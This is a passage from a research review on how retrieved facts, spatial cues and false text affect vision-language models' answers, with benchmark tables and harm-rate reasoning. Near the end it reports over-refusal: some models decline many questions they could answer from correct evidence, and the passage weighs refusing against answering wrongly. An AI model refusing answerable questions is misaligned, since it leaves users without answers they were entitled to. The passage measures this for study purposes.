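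| 4 | How is the bicycle related to the person holding the umbrella? | left of | 37.92% | 38.86% | +0.94 |
| 5 | The bicycle is left of someone. What is that person holding? | umbrella | 21.22% | 23.25% | +2.03 |
| 6 | What is left of the person holding the umbrella? | bicycle | 18.63% | 21.15% | +2.52 |

Accuracy fell on two types and rose on five. The larger fall, on type 1, amounts to about 14 of the 2,734 test questions.

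The rises are harder to explain, because these questions need no outside facts. On the versions that do need an outside fact, the same sixteen triples raised accuracy less, by 0.02 to 1.31 points. In a different experiment in the paper, the researchers trained MCAN's question encoder, the part that reads the question, to fill in missing words in sentences from the knowledge base, and then tested the model without any triples. Accuracy rose on types 0, 3, 4, 5 and 6 and fell on types 1 and 2, just as it had with the sixteen triples. The small changes in the table may therefore come from differences in training and have little to do with the retrieved facts.

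Even the correct fact helped much on only some question types. When the researchers supplied it, accuracy on the knowledge-based versions of types 2, 3 and 5 rose from 12.28% or less to between 63.66% and 90.90%. On type 4 it rose only from 9.22% to 12.67%, and on type 6 from 13.34% to 16.51%. A type 4 question might ask how the man is related to the object used for keeping off rain. The fact about umbrellas identifies the object, but the model still has to determine from the image that the man is holding it.

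### Why the two studies can differ

MCAN could learn during training that most of its triples were useless. Cao and colleagues added a layer to it that weights each triple, and trained the model on questions with retrieved triples attached. The search rarely found the supporting fact, so a model that relied on the triples would often have answered wrongly, and training would have pushed it to give them little weight.

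OFA could have learned the same thing, but only if it trained on unfiltered lists. The researchers do not say whether they trained a separate model for the condition with all the triples. Their FVQA results suggest that such choices matter. OFA Base scored 43.00% when it received five triples throughout, but 30.00% when it first trained on KVQA with five triples and then switched to a variable number for FVQA, even though the researchers fine-tuned it on FVQA after the switch. If they trained a new model for each condition, the loss on spatial questions also does not count as a harmful flip, which requires the same model in both runs.

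The two models also started with very different accuracies, so the same harm and repair rates would affect their scores differently. If both rates were 10%, a model that started at 89%, roughly OFA's accuracy on spatial questions, would lose 7.8 points, while one that started at 28%, about MCAN's accuracy on type 1, would gain 4.4 points.

KRVQA's flat averages can also hide questions that the model gets wrong only after triples are added. The net loss of 14 questions on type 1 could mean that the model lost 14 correct answers and gained none, or that it lost 214 and gained 200.

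The two models also received different kinds of triples. MCAN received sixteen facts related to nouns in the question, encoded as vectors. OFA received text about the lives of the people in the picture. That text is likely to include other people's names, and the answer to a KVQA question about who stands where is often a name.

### Newer models and larger numbers of facts

Recent models trained with a knowledge graph can use many facts without a net loss of accuracy. In *SmoGVLM*, Mondal, Singh and Panda (2026) fine-tuned LLaVA-7B with facts from ConceptNet, which a small additional network converts into vectors. Accuracy on ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice school science questions, was 69.42% with no graph, 83.94% with 50 nodes (concepts in the graph), 86.65% with 100 and 86.87% with 200. The researchers suspect that larger graphs would mostly add noise, but did not test this.

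The same method helped less on A-OKVQA, which asks about everyday photographs, raising accuracy from 79.3% to 79.5%. Mondal and colleagues argue that ConceptNet suits science questions better than A-OKVQA's, which require social and practical knowledge. They do not break the scores down by question type, and they compare separately fine-tuned models, so an unknown number of answers could have changed from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, with little effect on overall accuracy.

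In *mKG-RAG* (2025), accuracy on Encyclopedic-VQA also rose as the number of retrieved entities and relations grew from 1 to 20, but the gains became smaller after 10, which the paper attributes to longer inputs and more noise.

Models seem more likely to lose accuracy if they were not trained with the triples. In *MMCOMET*, Kim, Cabral and colleagues (2026) added text triples from ATOMIC2020, a knowledge graph about everyday events and social behavior, to the prompts of current open models. The task was to choose the best explanation for a question about a scene showing people. Accuracy fell from 65.3% to 62.7% for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL and from 72.1% to 71.1% for the 32-billion-parameter version, but rose from 73.8% to 74.1% for InternVL3-38B. The smallest model therefore had a harm rate of at least 4%. The same kind of triples made little difference on VQAv2, whose questions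 are mostly about what is visible.

Kim and colleagues also tested four models on MMStar, a collection of varied visual questions, with facts from their own graph, which links commonsense triples to pictures. These are the changes in points when the models received all the retrieved knowledge:

| Model | All questions | Logical reasoning | Coarse perception | Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 32B | −1.60 | +2.94 | −1.14 | −4.76 |
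| LLaVA, 34B | −3.40 | +4.41 | −3.41 | −4.76 |
| Mistral, 24B | −1.80 | −2.94 | +1.14 | −1.19 |
| Qwen, 8B | −1.60 | −1.47 | −3.41 | 0.00 |

All four models lost accuracy overall, and three lost it on coarse perception, which tests general impressions of an image. This resembles OFA's loss on spatial questions, but the categories are very small. The scores are consistent with 68 questions on logical reasoning, 88 on coarse perception and 84 on math. If those counts are right, each model's number of correct answers changed by at most four in each of these categories.

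Irrelevant triples about the image itself can also lower accuracy, perhaps more when a question takes several reasoning steps (hops). *KG-ViP* (Li, Ke and colleagues, 2026) removes irrelevant objects from the scene graph before combining it with a knowledge graph. Without this filtering, the score fell by 0.36 points on a version of FVQA with mainly one-hop questions and by 4.45 points on multi-hop questions about films. However, the two sets also differ in subject and difficulty, so the number of hops may not explain the whole gap.

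A model's confidence in its first answer may predict the risk of lost accuracy better than the category of the question, but the evidence is mixed on whether high or low confidence is riskier. *A Knowledge Noise Mitigation Framework for Knowledge-based Visual Question Answering* (2025) warns that retrieved text can lower accuracy on questions that a model already answers with high confidence. Kim and colleagues found that text triples did more damage when the model was undecided between two answers. Both could be true, since a confident model has little to gain from extra facts, while an undecided one is more easily switched to the wrong answer.

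The strongest evidence that irrelevant triples are harmless comes from questions without images. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026) tested six language models on questions about a knowledge graph and found that accuracy changed by 0.3 points when only about half of the supplied triples were the right ones. But these questions depended heavily on the graph. Under a strict instruction, the models scored 57.9% with the correct context and 0.5% with a wrong one, which was no better than with no context. The models therefore had almost no correct answers that irrelevant triples could change, whereas a vision-language model can often answer from the image alone.

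## Do extra facts help or hurt questions about where things are?

Facts about the particular picture, such as "the chair is left of the table", tend to help models answer questions about where things are. General facts, such as "people sit on chairs", help some models if the facts closely match the question, and otherwise lower accuracy. The main evidence comes from *When More Is Less* (Akasaka and Han, 2026), which tested both kinds of fact on three small vision-language models. It also found that one description of the picture worked better than several, and that descriptions in words worked better than raw numbers.

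### Why a general fact cannot locate an object

Like the triple that places taps in bathrooms, "people sit on chairs" is only a generalization. A search returns it whether the man in a photograph is sitting on a chair or standing behind it, so it can't help a model tell which he is doing.

A retrieved fact can still suggest an answer by making one arrangement seem more likely, and relying on it may even raise average accuracy. Suppose a test asks whether the man is on the chair in 100 photographs, and he is in 80 of them. Without facts, a model correctly answers 62 of those 80 questions and 16 of the other 20, for a total of 78. If it is then given the fact that people sit on chairs and always answers yes, its total rises to 80. But it is now wrong about all 20 photographs in which the man is not on the chair, including the 16 it had answered correctly. Those 16 harmful flips are about a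 fifth of its original right answers.

A model can also draw an answer from its own general knowledge. In *Chain-of-Thought Degrades Visual Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs*, Kancheti, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026) showed a blank gray image to ViGoRL, a model trained for spatial reasoning, and asked where the cave was in relation to the trees. One option was that the image did not show the answer. ViGoRL instead described a cave entrance at the bottom of the image, below the trees, and gave coordinates for it. The researchers attribute this to the general knowledge that caves are usually below trees.

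A measurement, such as "the man is behind the chair", depends on the picture. The program that produces it may misjudge a distance, but a correct measurement contains at least part of the answer. The biographical triples that lowered OFA's accuracy on spatial questions were general facts, because they would have been the same wherever the people stood.

### What Akasaka and Han tested

Akasaka and Han tested three models, Qwen-2-VL-7B, LLaVA-Next-1.6-7B and BLIP-3-5B, and varied only their input. They used two datasets. In VSR, the model judges whether a statement such as "the teddy bear is left of the cat" is true of a photograph, and the statements cover 66 kinds of spatial relation. EmbSpatial's questions are about scenes cluttered with irrelevant objects.

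The baseline input contained the image, a caption, a description of the task and the answer options. To this the researchers added three types of information, separately and in combination:

- **Spatial cues measured from the image.** Standard vision programs found the objects, outlined them, and estimated how far each was from the camera and which way it faced. Three of the resulting cues were numerical: the coordinates of a box around each object, its distance, and the angle it faced. The other six were in words and described left or right, above or below, facing direction, near or far, overlap, and relative size.
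- **Commonsense statements from ATOMIC2020.** This is the knowledge graph that Kim and colleagues also used. A program chose statements that were similar in meaning to the caption and the detected objects.
- **Reasoning instructions.** These told the model to work step by step and use the supplied information before answering.

### Commonsense facts help only when they match closely

Akasaka and Han used a similarity threshold to filter the commonsense statements given to the model, and raised it from 0.1 to 0.9. On VSR, all three models did best with thresholds between 0.7 and 0.9, which let through only a few closely matching statements. Accuracy fell at lower thresholds, and was below the baseline at 0.2 for Qwen and BLIP-3 and at 0.4 for LLaVA.

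A higher threshold leaves fewer but more relevant statements, so this test can't separate the effect of relevance from the effect of quantity. If almost no statements pass at 0.9, the model is close to its baseline anyway. Testing the same number of statements at each threshold would show how much relevance matters by itself.

Commonsense facts may not have helped LLaVA at all. When the researchers compared the best setting for each type of input, these facts helped Qwen and BLIP-3 but lowered LLaVA's accuracy by 0.6% (the paper reports changes in accuracy as percentages but seems to mean percentage points). A high threshold may therefore only have reduced the loss in LLaVA's accuracy.

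Each statement was about physical objects, events or social interactions. At high thresholds, all three kinds reached similar accuracy, although we might expect those about physical objects to suit spatial questions best. At middle thresholds, the statements about physical objects gave unstable results. This fits the argument about chairs. A statement about what people do with a chair is closer to the topic of the question than one about feelings, but neither gives the chair's position.

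General facts may be more useful when they are chosen using pictures. Kim and colleagues built a graph that links statements to pictures, so a search can compare those pictures with the image in the question. On their test about scenes with people, text triples had lowered accuracy for two of the three models, but facts chosen using pictures raised it for all three, by 0.3 to 1.5 points. Those questions were mostly about what people are doing and why, so the results don't show that such facts would help models work out where things are.

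### One cue in words worked best

Measured spatial cues gave the most consistent improvements in Akasaka and Han's study, with gains of up to 9.6%. The most useful cue depended on the model and the dataset:

| Model | Best cue on VSR | Best cue on EmbSpatial |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2-VL-7B | depth | above or below |
| LLaVA-Next-1.6-7B | facing direction | overlap |
| BLIP-3-5B | left or right | left or right |

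The researchers suggest that depth and facing direction matter more on VSR because many of its relations are three-dimensional, while relations in the flat image are more useful in EmbSpatial's cluttered scenes. BLIP-3 doesn't fit this pattern, since it did best with left and right on both datasets.

Adding angles and distances as numbers lowered accuracy for most models, by up to 9.2%, while giving the same information in words improved it. If the input gives a chair's distance as 3.2 meters and a table's as 2.7, the model still has to compare the numbers to work out which object is closer. "The chair is farther away than the table" makes that step unnecessary. Angles are harder still to interpret, because their meaning depends on which direction is zero degrees.

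*When Depth Is Better Told Than Shown* (2026) builds a method on the same idea. A program estimates depth across the whole image, takes the values for only the objects in the question, and turns them into a short sentence comparing them. The model receives that sentence and the original image, but not the depth map. *SpatiaLQA* (2026) also found that simply adding physical or visual cues, such as depth maps, did not improve a model's spatial and logical reasoning. A scene graph of the key objects did help, and it helped more when the system used depth maps and object outlines to build it.

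Akasaka and Han then added the cues one at a time, starting with the one that had worked best alone. Accuracy peaked with a single cue and generally declined as they added more, with a marked drop at around five. No model did better with more than four cues than with three. The benefits of spatial cues, commonsense facts and reasoning instructions also did not add up when combined, and in several cases combining them lowered accuracy significantly compared with simpler inputs. The researchers call this "cognitive overload".

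The order of the cues could also explain this result. They were added according to how well each had worked alone, best first, so the quality of the information fell as the quantity rose. The raw numbers that did harm by themselves would have been added toward the end. Adding the cues in random order, or adding several helpful ones at a time, would better test whether quantity itself is the problem.

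Choosing the best setting after seeing the results also exaggerates the gains. If all nine cues were useless and each changed accuracy by a random amount, with a standard deviation of one point, the best of the nine would still show a gain of about 1.5 points on average. This effect can't explain a gain of 9.6%, but it may explain some of the smaller ones. For the same reason, accuracy may have declined after the first cue partly because the score with that cue was high by luck.

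### The teddy bear and the cat

The reasoning instructions raised accuracy on EmbSpatial for LLaVA and BLIP-3, by up to 12.2%, but lowered accuracy on VSR by up to 2.0%. Akasaka and Han illustrate the losses with a photograph of a teddy bear and a cat. The bear is to the right of the cat from the camera's viewpoint but to the left from the cat's own viewpoint, and the question doesn't specify which viewpoint to use.

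When the model reasoned step by step, it started from the bear being on the right, concluded that the bear could not be on the left, and gave the wrong answer. That inference is valid only if the viewpoint stays the same, and here the bear is right of the cat from one viewpoint and left of it from another. A measured cue might not have prevented the mistake, because a program that compares positions in the image would report that the bear is on the right, which is accurate for the camera but supports the same wrong conclusion.

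In the paper's second example, a cat is sitting on an umbrella and the question is about how close they are. The answer is the same from every viewpoint, and the model reached it by reasoning step by step. Akasaka and Han conclude that such reasoning helps when the model starts from precise and unambiguous information. The two examples make this plausible, but they don't show how much of the loss on VSR comes from unstated viewpoints.

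Kancheti and colleagues found similar losses in a larger study. They tested 17 models on 13 spatial datasets, and asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered accuracy by about 3% on average. On VSR, Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 85.4% to 81.8%. GPT-5 lost much less, with its average over the 13 datasets falling from 69.65% to 69.00%. GPT-4o gained half a point.

Zhang (2026), in *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong*, traced how these losses arise. One test used pairs of pictures that were identical except for which of two overlapping shapes was in front. Each model wrote its reasoning about one picture. Zhang then removed the conclusion and asked the model for an answer, showing it either the same picture or its twin. The score is 100 if the answers fully follow the image and 0 if they ignore it. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 62.3 when it answered directly but 8.4 when its earlier reasoning was in the prompt. Once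 a spatial relation was written down, the model mostly answered from the text.

A written relation can therefore correct an answer or make it wrong. In another test, Zhang replaced the first relation that Qwen3-VL-32B had written and let the model continue from there. Its accuracy was 96.4% when it answered directly, 99.2% after a true relation and 17.6% after a false one. Even after writing a true relation, the seven smaller open models in the main tests got 29.5% of questions wrong when the question reversed the relation, for example by asking "Is K behind F?" after the model had written that F was in front of K. They got 2.4% wrong when the question repeated the relation. A correct cue may thus work better if its wording matches the question's.

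The relations in these tests came from the models' own reasoning or from Zhang's edits to it, so text from a search program may have less influence. The best commercial models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6-Astra and Gemini-4-Argon, followed the image when it contradicted their earlier reasoning, so Akasaka and Han's results may not apply to the strongest current models. Three other commercial models, which Zhang ran with their built-in reasoning turned off, followed the text.

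Zhang also counted how many individual answers changed, which Akasaka and Han did not. On one set of 1,600 questions, step-by-step reasoning lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy by only 1.6 points, from 78.9% to 77.3%. Yet 252 answers went from right to wrong and 227 from wrong to right, so the model lost a fifth of the answers it had originally got right. These changes came from reasoning rather than added facts, but the small average changes in Akasaka and Han's study could hide just as many flips.

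### Measuring a street scene

Cheng (2026), in *DM-KG*, gave GPT-5.4 a graph of distances and directions measured from street photographs. One program outlines each object, and another estimates its depth, or distance from the camera. The system discards the lowest and highest tenth of the depth values within the outline and takes the median of the rest. It uses the middle of the outline as the object's location in the image.

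Simple geometry turns these into a position on the ground. If an object's center is *u* pixels to the right of the image's center, its depth is *z* and the camera's focal length is *f* pixels, then it lies *x* = *uz*/*f* to the right of the camera's line of sight. For example, a bicycle 200 pixels left of center at a depth of 10 meters, photographed with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, is 200 × 10 / 1,000 = 2 meters to the left. If a car is 1 meter to the right at a depth of 14 meters, it is 3 meters to the right of the bicycle and 4 meters farther from the camera, so the distance between them is √(3² + 4²) = 5 meters. The direction from the bicycle to the car is about 37 degrees to the right of straight ahead, which the graph also records as one o'clock.

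The graph leaves out irrelevant pairs. It includes two objects only if both are within 40 meters of the camera and less than 30 meters apart. The model receives this graph as text, together with the photograph and step-by-step guidance. Cheng compared the answers with those of GPT-5.4 alone, using more than 200 images:

| | GPT-5.4 alone | GPT-5.4 with the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Correct distance answers (within 25%) | 56.3% | 56.3% |
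| Average distance error | 5.60 m | 3.86 m |
| Correct direction answers | 90.7% | 95.3% |
| Average direction error | 9.56° | 3.27° |

(The paper reports a 65.8% reduction in direction error and describes it as a fall from 7.71 degrees. That is the error of SpatialRGPT, a specialized spatial model. The percentage matches the fall from GPT-5.4's 9.56 degrees.)

The graph made direction answers much more precise and more often correct. Only 4.7% of them were wrong with the graph, so if both runs used the same questions, at most 4.7 answers per hundred could have gone from right to wrong, which is a harm rate of no more than 5.2%. Accuracy on distance questions was 56.3% both with and without the graph, which is consistent with anything from no changed answers to a harm rate of 78%.

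Measurement errors may explain why the graph did not produce more correct distance answers. For two objects 5 meters apart, a correct answer must be within 1.25 meters. The most accurate depth program Cheng tested was off by an average of 0.26 meters for things 5 to 10 meters away, but by 1.73 meters for things more than 20 meters away. The method also treats each object as a single point, which poorly represents long objects such as fences, and it requires the camera's focal length.

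This graph contains many numbers and relations, both of which lowered accuracy in Akasaka and Han's tests. But GPT-5.4 is a far stronger model, and it has little to interpret because the graph gives the distances and directions needed for Cheng's questions almost directly. Cheng does not report results without the distance limits or without the step-by-step guidance, so it is unclear how much each contributes.

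### When a graph replaces the picture

A graph made from images can also leave out what a spatial question needs. *Spatiotemporal Knowledge Graphs as Persistent Scene Memory for Embodied Question Answering* (Al Mdfaa, Lukina and colleagues, 2025) describes VL-KnG, which processes a video once, turns it into a graph, and then answers questions from the graph's text without going back to the video. Answering this way takes about 0.8 seconds per question, compared with more than 20 seconds for large models that process the frames directly.

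The graph stores relations between objects in each frame, using a fixed list of 20 terms such as "on", "behind", "near" and "left of". It has no distances or three-dimensional positions. It can record that two chairs are near a table, but that doesn't show which chair is nearer.

On multiple-choice questions about spatial relations, VL-KnG scored 47% to 49% when it used Gemini 2.5 Flash to build a graph and answer from it. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 57% and Qwen3.5-Plus scored 63% when they viewed the frames directly, but this comparison also involves different models. With Qwen3.5-Plus, VL-KnG scored 59% to 65%, about the same as that model scored by viewing the frames. The scores are consistent with a set of only 49 questions, in which case each question would be worth about two points.

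A comparison with the same model is available for OpenEQA, a larger set of questions about indoor scenes, only some of which are spatial. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 69.8 when it viewed the frames, while VL-KnG scored between 50.7 and 55.2. The researchers found that the graph did well when it had stored the relevant property, such as an object's material, and failed on questions that required precise spatial reasoning or visual details missing from its text. These losses differ from harmful flips because the model received the graph instead of the images, so it could not check the picture.

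## What happens when the facts are false or about the wrong thing?

Vision-language models often repeat false information from the text they receive, even when the image contradicts it. In ordinary retrieval, the text may be accurate but about the wrong thing, because the system mistook what was in the picture for something similar. Extra passages can make this worse. One model answered 24% of InfoSeek's questions correctly with the best passage but 10% with the best five. Sometimes a model should decline to answer when given such text, but many models rarely do, and strict instructions to decline also make them refuse questions they could have answered.

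### True facts about the wrong thing

Many systems that use an encyclopedia start by comparing the picture in the question with the pictures in the articles. Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Ground Then Rank*, measured how well this works with EVA-CLIP, a large CLIP-type model. The best match was the right article for 45.6% of questions on InfoSeek and 13.4% on Encyclopedic-VQA. The best twenty matches included the right article for only 77.9% and 48.8% of questions on the two datasets.

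Suppose a picture shows the ocean liner SS Monterey, and the question is when the ship was launched. If the system mistakes the ship for RMS Mauretania, it may retrieve a sentence giving the Mauretania's launch date. The sentence is true and closely matches the question, so the model can't detect the mistake from the text alone. It would have to recognize that the picture shows a different ship.

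*Too Late to Recall* (2025) includes a manual check of 100 pictures for which the model Pixtral-12B did not give the expected name. Some of its answers were just imprecise, such as Jackson County for City Point, a town in that county. A few were far off, such as "European Union" for a picture of a hotel with a European Union flag on it.

Models can often recall the fact they need but fail to identify what the picture shows. *Find the Clue, Not the Scene* (2026) tested four models that reason before answering, on questions that refer to a person or thing only through its picture. Naming the person or thing in the question corrected 84.9% of the failures that the paper analyzed. Ma, Wu and colleagues found that models are better at picking the right name from a short list than at producing it. When their system had Qwen2.5-VL-7B choose among the names of the twenty retrieved articles, the right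 article came first for 58.4% of InfoSeek questions, up from 45.6%. The model could therefore sometimes detect that the top article was about the wrong thing, but a standard prompt doesn't include an instruction to check.

Text about the wrong thing may also contradict what the model already knows. *CC-VQA* (2026), which analyzed 10,000 InfoSeek questions with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, attributes lost accuracy to conflicts between retrieved text and the model's existing knowledge. It notes that similarity search can retrieve inaccurate text that misleads the model.

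### Five passages can be worse than one

Zhao and colleagues varied the number of passages that LLaVA-1.5-7B received for InfoSeek questions. In one condition CLIP searched for the passages, and in the other the researchers supplied oracle context:

| Passages | Found by CLIP | Oracle context |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.01% | 8.01% |
| 1 | 24.21% | 43.31% |
| 3 | 15.68% | 44.01% |
| 5 | 9.86% | 40.46% |

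CLIP's top five passages include its top one, so any useful passage ranked first was still in the prompt when accuracy fell to 9.86%. The model answered at least 14.35% of the questions correctly with one passage but incorrectly with five, which is at least 59% of those it got right with one. The longer prompt is unlikely to explain most of this, because going from one oracle passage to five lowered accuracy by only 2.85 points. CLIP's lower-ranked passages are more likely to be about something else, and each may contain a plausible wrong answer.

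How the model processes the passages also matters. After Zhao and colleagues changed its attention, going from one CLIP passage to five lowered accuracy only from 27.32% to 21.20%.

These losses are mostly not harmful flips, since the model had few right answers to lose before it received any passages. Basavaraj and Chandel provide a better test, because their questions are about visible objects, colors and positions. They gave four models a true document together with false copies of it, which differed only in the answer. The first row of this table follows from their other results, and the rest are the scores they report:

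| Input | InternVL3-8B | Qwen2-VL-7B | LLaVA-1.6-7B | LLaVA-0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | about 73% | about 75% | about 75% | about 68% |
| True document | 92.7% | 94.2% | 93.9% | 92.5% |
| True document and 1 false | 81.2% | 80.0% | 75.9% | 70.1% |
| True document and 5 false | 69.3% | 58.4% | 54.4% | 38.1% |
| True document and 20 false | 48.7% | 36.6% | 28.1% | 20.2% |

Every model still did slightly better than with the image alone when one false document was added to the true one, but worse when five were added. With twenty, the harm rate was at least 33% for InternVL3 and at least 70% for the smallest LLaVA model. The twenty false documents were near-copies of one sentence, which is a harsher test than most searches would produce, but the models could have ignored them all and answered from the image.

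Gemini 3.8 Flash, a recent commercial model, was also vulnerable. On 500 of the questions, it scored 96.8% with a true document and 60.2% with a false one.

An answer that matches false text doesn't always come from the text. Basavaraj and Chandel paired their questions so that, for example, the first picture shows a cat while its document mentions a dog, and the second shows a dog while its document mentions a cat. A model that follows the text answers "dog" and then "cat", while one that follows the pictures answers "cat" and then "dog". But in 28% to 41% of the pairs, the models gave the same answer both times, which suggests that they favored one of the two answers.

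### Errors in the answer key

Some of the false facts are in the benchmarks. Ma, Rayeed and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Resolving Pitfalls of Knowledge-Based VQA Benchmarks*, used a language model to check whether the relevant Wikipedia article supports each reference answer. The model found no support for about 22% of the answers in InfoSeek and 1% in Encyclopedic-VQA. For example, InfoSeek gives the elevation of the Wright Brothers National Memorial as 10 feet, but the article doesn't mention the elevation. Other reference answers contradict the article: InfoSeek gives the mass of a McLaren car as 1,302 kilograms, while the article gives 1,301. InfoSeek has more of these problems because its answers come from Wikidata, while the systems search Wikipedia.

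Many questions are also too vague to have a single answer. "How big can this plant become?" could refer to height or width. The researchers judged 47% of InfoSeek's questions and 59% of Encyclopedic-VQA's to be ambiguous. They then corrected the questions and answers and retested the same systems. One comparison covered 664 InfoSeek questions for which a system called EchoSight had selected text about the right thing. Where only the question needed rewording, accuracy rose from 60.1% to 75.1%.

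A faulty answer key can create false flips. It can also mark a model's correct answers as wrong, so if the retrieved text then leads the model to a wrong answer, the evaluation misses the harm. After the repairs, Qwen2.5-VL's InfoSeek score, apparently measured without retrieval, rose from 21.4% to 28.3%.

### A second object in the picture

Pictures in these benchmarks usually show one main thing, which makes it easier to find the right article. To test a harder case, Ma, Rayeed and colleagues joined a second picture to each one. For example, they put a photograph of Lake Turgoyak to the left of a photograph of Elk Lake and changed the question to ask about the lake on the right. In another version, the second picture showed a lizard and the question stayed the same.

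| System | InfoSeek, original | With a similar thing | With a different thing | Encyclopedic-VQA, original | With a similar thing | With a different thing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBA (from *Ground Then Rank*) | 40.1% | 21.4% | 21.6% | 38.4% | 19.8% | 16.6% |
| Wiki-PRF | 43.9% | 23.6% | 25.9% | 32.8% | 23.1% | 22.5% |
| EchoSight | 38.7% | 15.9% | 17.8% | 42.0% | 19.3% | 18.5% |

Most of these scores fell by about half. The search compares whole pictures, so a second object can lead it to the wrong article. On InfoSeek, the share of questions for which the right article came first fell from about 43% to 14.7% when the second object was similar to the first, and to 20.4% when it was different. People given the right article answered 86% to 96% of a sample correctly, so the questions were still clear enough to answer.

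Much of the fall in retrieval came from the unusual layout. Adding an empty panel instead of a second picture reduced the share of right articles to 26.2%. The loss might therefore be smaller in an ordinary photograph with two objects. The answers lost here don't count as harmful flips, because the researchers changed the image as well as the retrieved text.

### False descriptions of the picture

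Lai and Huang (2026), in *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*, tested models on text that misdescribes the picture. Half of their 998 cases use AI-generated pictures of odd scenes, such as ice cream in a microwave, and half use ordinary photographs. For each picture, Gemini 3 Flash wrote a question and a one-sentence false description. For the odd pictures, the description states what people would normally expect to see, so a picture of coffee with salt comes with text about sugar.

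The researchers combined the picture and the text in three ways:

- **Joint prompt.** The model received both at once, with an instruction to trust the picture if they conflicted.
- **Staged method.** The model first described the picture without seeing the text. A second call then received the question, the description and the text, and chose an answer. Its instructions favored the description if the model had been confident in it.
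- **Two steps with the text visible.** This used the same two calls, but the first one also included the text.

These are the scores on the odd pictures with false text. The first column is for the picture and question alone.

| Model | Picture only | Joint prompt | Two steps, text visible | Staged method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 26.3% | 7.9% | 63.7% | 84.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.3% | 66.7% | 81.8% | 86.4% |
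| Qwen3-Thinking | 35.7% | 41.7% | 75.6% | 80.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.6% | 52.3% | 71.7% | 79.9% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 36.1% | 49.3% | 64.0% | 58.8% |
| Qwen3-Instruct | 56.2% | 77.8% | 64.5% | 68.0% |

The staged method beat the joint prompt for every model except Qwen3-Instruct. Most of the improvement came from using two steps, since scores for the other five models also rose when the model could see the text in both steps. Hiding the text from the first step added another 20.5 points for GPT-5.1 but less than 10 for four other models, and it lowered Kimi's score.

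Five of the six models did better with a false description than with the picture alone. Lai and Huang suggest that text can help some models make sense of a picture. The wording of the questions may be a simpler explanation. One question asks what utensil people typically use to eat soup from a bowl, and the reference answer is "fork" because the picture shows one. A model that answers "spoon" answers the question as written but gets no credit. Many of the answers marked wrong in Claude's score of 8.6% may therefore be sensible, and the joint prompt's instruction to trust the picture may have made the task clearer.

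The ordinary photographs avoid this problem because they show what people would expect. On these, false text lowered GPT-5.1's score from 64.0% to 39.1%, a loss of at least 39% of the credit it had earned without text. When the false description was hedged, as in "The scene resembles a woman holding balloons", the score was 64.1%, almost the same as without text.

The source of the text also mattered. For 100 of the odd pictures, the researchers had GPT-4o write new false descriptions. GPT-5.1 then scored 68.0% with the joint prompt and 85.0% with the staged method. The other three models did better with the joint prompt than with the staged method, scoring 89% against 85% for Gemini, 84% against 68% for Qwen3-Instruct and 88% against 72% for Kimi. GPT-5.1's score of 7.9% therefore does not reliably predict how it would handle false text from another source.

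Lai and Huang describe five kinds of error on the odd pictures. A model may answer from general expectations, such as "leftovers" for the food in the microwave, or copy the false text, as GPT-5.1 did when it answered "sugar" for the coffee. It may blend several sources into an answer that fits none of them. It may detect the conflict but not answer the question. Or its answer may be too general, as when Qwen3-Instruct described a cricket as a "grasshopper or katydid". The staged method can prevent copying, but it can't recover details missing from the first description.

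Relying on the picture alone also has an advantage in this test, because the picture is always right. But when Basavaraj and Chandel heavily blurred the pictures and supplied correct documents, the same approach lowered accuracy by 47 to 53 points.

### When is it right to decline?

A model should ignore irrelevant retrieved facts when it can answer from the picture, as with "What is left of the man?" If the question is when a church was built, and the only article retrieved is about another church, the model should decline unless it already knows the date. Moratelli, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on questions of this second type in *Benchmarking Deflection and Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*. They kept only questions that four strong open models had all answered wrongly without outside knowledge, and told the 20 models to rely solely on the evidence supplied.

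The 2,775 questions came with no evidence, correct evidence, a mixture of correct and misleading evidence, or only misleading evidence. This table gives the main results for five of the models. Every answer counted as right, refused or wrong. Each pair of columns shows two of these shares, and the third is the remainder of 100%.

| Model | Correct evidence: right | Correct evidence: refused | Mixed evidence: right | Mixed evidence: wrong | Misleading evidence: refused | Misleading evidence: wrong |
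|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 73.1% | 14.3% | 59.5% | 25.5% | 61.2% | 34.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.8% | 26.3% | 51.0% | 20.5% | 76.1% | 22.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 49.1% | 41.7% | 32.1% | 8.5% | 88.3% | 11.1% |
| Mistral-Small-3.1 | 42.6% | 47.1% | 23.5% | 14.9% | 83.8% | 15.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 61.0% | 5.1% | 45.2% | 49.5% | 13.7% | 83.9% |

When all the evidence was misleading, Claude Opus 4 declined to answer 88.3% of the questions, while Qwen2.5-VL answered 83.9% wrongly. But Claude also declined to answer 41.7% of the questions when all the evidence was correct.

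Which behavior is better depends on how harmful a wrong answer is. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a refusal scores 0 and a wrong answer loses *c* points. A model that is right with probability *p* scores *p* − (1 − *p*)*c* on average by answering, so it should answer only if *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). That threshold is 50% if a wrong answer loses as much as a right one gains, and 80% if it loses four times as much. By this measure, GPT-5 does better than Claude Opus 4 on mixed evidence as long as *c* is less than about 1.6.

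A model that refuses to answer can also discard a right answer. GPT-5 answered 23.7% of the questions correctly with no evidence but only 4.1% with misleading evidence, so it lost at least 83% of its original right answers. Some of those losses were probably refusals, which followed the instruction to use only the supplied evidence. That instruction makes sense if users need to trace every answer to a source, but it can stop the model from giving right answers that it could produce without the evidence.

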